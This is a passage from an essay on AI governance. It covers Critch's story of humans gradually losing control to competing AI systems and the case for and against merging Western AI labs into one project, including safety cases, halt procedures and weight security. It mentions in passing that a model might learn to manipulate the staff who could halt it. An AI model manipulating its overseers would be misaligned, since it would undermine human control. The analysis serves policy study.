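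Critch then changes the details, so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do in one version and the banks keep up by automating themselves in another, but the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. He thinks companies that lower their safety standards to keep up with each other are already an example. If he is right, fixing or shutting down one AI system won't help much, and governments have to reduce the competitive pressure.

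Other researchers replied that the AI managers in the story are simply misaligned. If a company's AI served the shareholders, it would not let them run out of food. It would warn the board and could help the company reach an agreement with its competitors. On this view, researchers should concentrate on making each system reliable, because reliable systems can then help people cooperate.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. A board might tell its AI to check in less often because rival boards had already done the same. The AI would be following instructions, but the board would have less influence over the company. Small errors could also accumulate. A system with a 99.99% chance of acting as intended on each decision has almost no chance of doing so a million times in a row, if its errors are independent.

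The critics have a good point about the ending, since it is hard to see why well-aligned systems would let their owners starve. Critch's account of how people lose influence is more convincing, and it could easily apply to AI laboratories. If one laboratory shortens human review to speed up its research, the others have a reason to do the same, even if every agent follows its instructions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise count a gradual loss of control to aligned AI as a separate catastrophic risk. *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, posted in response to Critch, ends in a similar disaster but assumes that alignment is hard.

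A merger would end competition between the merged developers but not between the businesses that use their AI, so Critch's story could still happen with a single supplier.

### The case for one project

The clearest benefit of a single project is that it would not have to race a domestic rival. If it found a problem, it could stop without losing its place to a less careful company. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore thinks that a government project could apply one set of thresholds for pausing and keep to them. In her paper, she takes no position on whether the government should create such a project, and warns that a badly designed one might be worse than the present arrangement.

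She proposes that any member of the technical staff should be able to halt a training run by calling a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need approval from more senior staff, and a board with legal powers from Congress would make the final decision.

The board would also have to approve each new model before the project's own researchers could use it, since their use of the model closes the self-improvement loop. Staff would first have to present a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low), and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much stronger than today's, so she expects the project would need to pause.

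Private companies could adopt all of these procedures, but they would still have to worry that a competitor would overtake them during a pause. A merger solves that problem, but Forethought thinks the gain may be modest, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. The point about regulation looked stronger in 2024 than in late 2026, when the White House Accord was still voluntary and didn't limit the pace of research.

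Merging would also pool the safety researchers, who could all study the strongest model and wouldn't have to solve the same problem separately at each company. Separate companies could get much of this benefit by sharing their safety methods, but that wouldn't give outside researchers access to an unreleased model. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the merged project keep a separate team for each approach to safety, since nobody knows which will work.

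A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could get more help from the government. According to a RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, private companies may be unable to keep model weights from a determined state without such help. But a merged project would be a more valuable target, so Forethought expects spies to attack it earlier and more seriously. If it grew very large, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought thinks the merged project would be better at keeping weights from less capable thieves than from China, and that the government could protect several companies if it chose to.

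### The risks of a merger

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising Western AI development is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would work closely with the US government, so there would be fewer independent centres of power. Competing companies have a reason to keep selling access, because one that stops loses ground to its rivals. The government could require a single project to sell access widely and accept outside checks, but with no competitors, the project could drop these rules without losing anything. Forethought had not seen a plan that would reliably prevent this.

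The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would be one restraint. She also wants an internal audit team and a plan for dealing with internal attempts to seize power. These measures work only if the government continues to respect them, and they would do much more to prevent an accident than to stop a president who decided to take control of the project.

Less outside scrutiny would make abuse and accidents harder to detect. In a secret national project, competing companies could not test the models, and staff might be reluctant to speak out. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that US law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which could be hard to prove for a risk from AI. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

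A merger might also intensify a race with China. Combining American computing capacity would probably speed up research at first, and a longer lead would give the United States more time to be careful. But China could respond by combining its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country's decision to race depends partly on what its rivals do, so a crash programme meant to win a race could help create one. American politicians would also find it hard to pause a project they had set up to beat China.

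The choice depends largely on whether misaligned AI or concentrated power seems the larger danger. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at under 10%, lower than many other researchers do. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher, and that a domestic race is a large part of the cause, could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for a slower, more careful project.

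Forethought disputes the argument, made by some supporters of a merger, that rising training costs will leave the industry with one developer anyway. If a leading model costs $100 billion to train and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies could each train one and still make a profit. Governments can also work with several contractors, as they do in defence, and competition law discourages monopolies.

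### International and mixed arrangements

An international project could avoid a race between countries if all the main powers joined. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that such a project could balance research on capabilities and safety, and that its members could restrict it when necessary. However, it would need a level of cooperation between governments that may be unprecedented, and it might become much more powerful than any one of them.

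Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it describes as work in progress, considers how governments might organise a joint project to build AGI. One possible model is Intelsat, the international consortium that built a global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's podcast on the series, following this model would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a scientific project. A coalition led by the United States would be easier to set up than one that included China, but it would not end the race with China, which is the most important foreign race.

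Forethought thinks that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One of its suggestions is to centralise only part of the work. A central project would only train and test basic models, then share versions almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. This would end the domestic race to train larger models and give the public access to them. But every company's product would inherit the basic model's flaws, so the companies would be poor at catching each other's failures.

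Its other suggestion is that several developers continue to train their own models but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. Their models would remain more varied, and no company could move to the next level alone. The companies would still have to secure several sites, and the central body would need enough expertise to judge their plans.

A single project would need protection from companies and politicians who wanted to control it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which discusses economies of interacting AI agents, warns that too much centralisation creates a serious risk that such interests will take control. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends both competition between private, public and open-source AI and independent oversight bodies with the legal power to make companies hand over evidence. The most dangerous models would have to be kept out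 of open-source development, since nobody can reverse their release.
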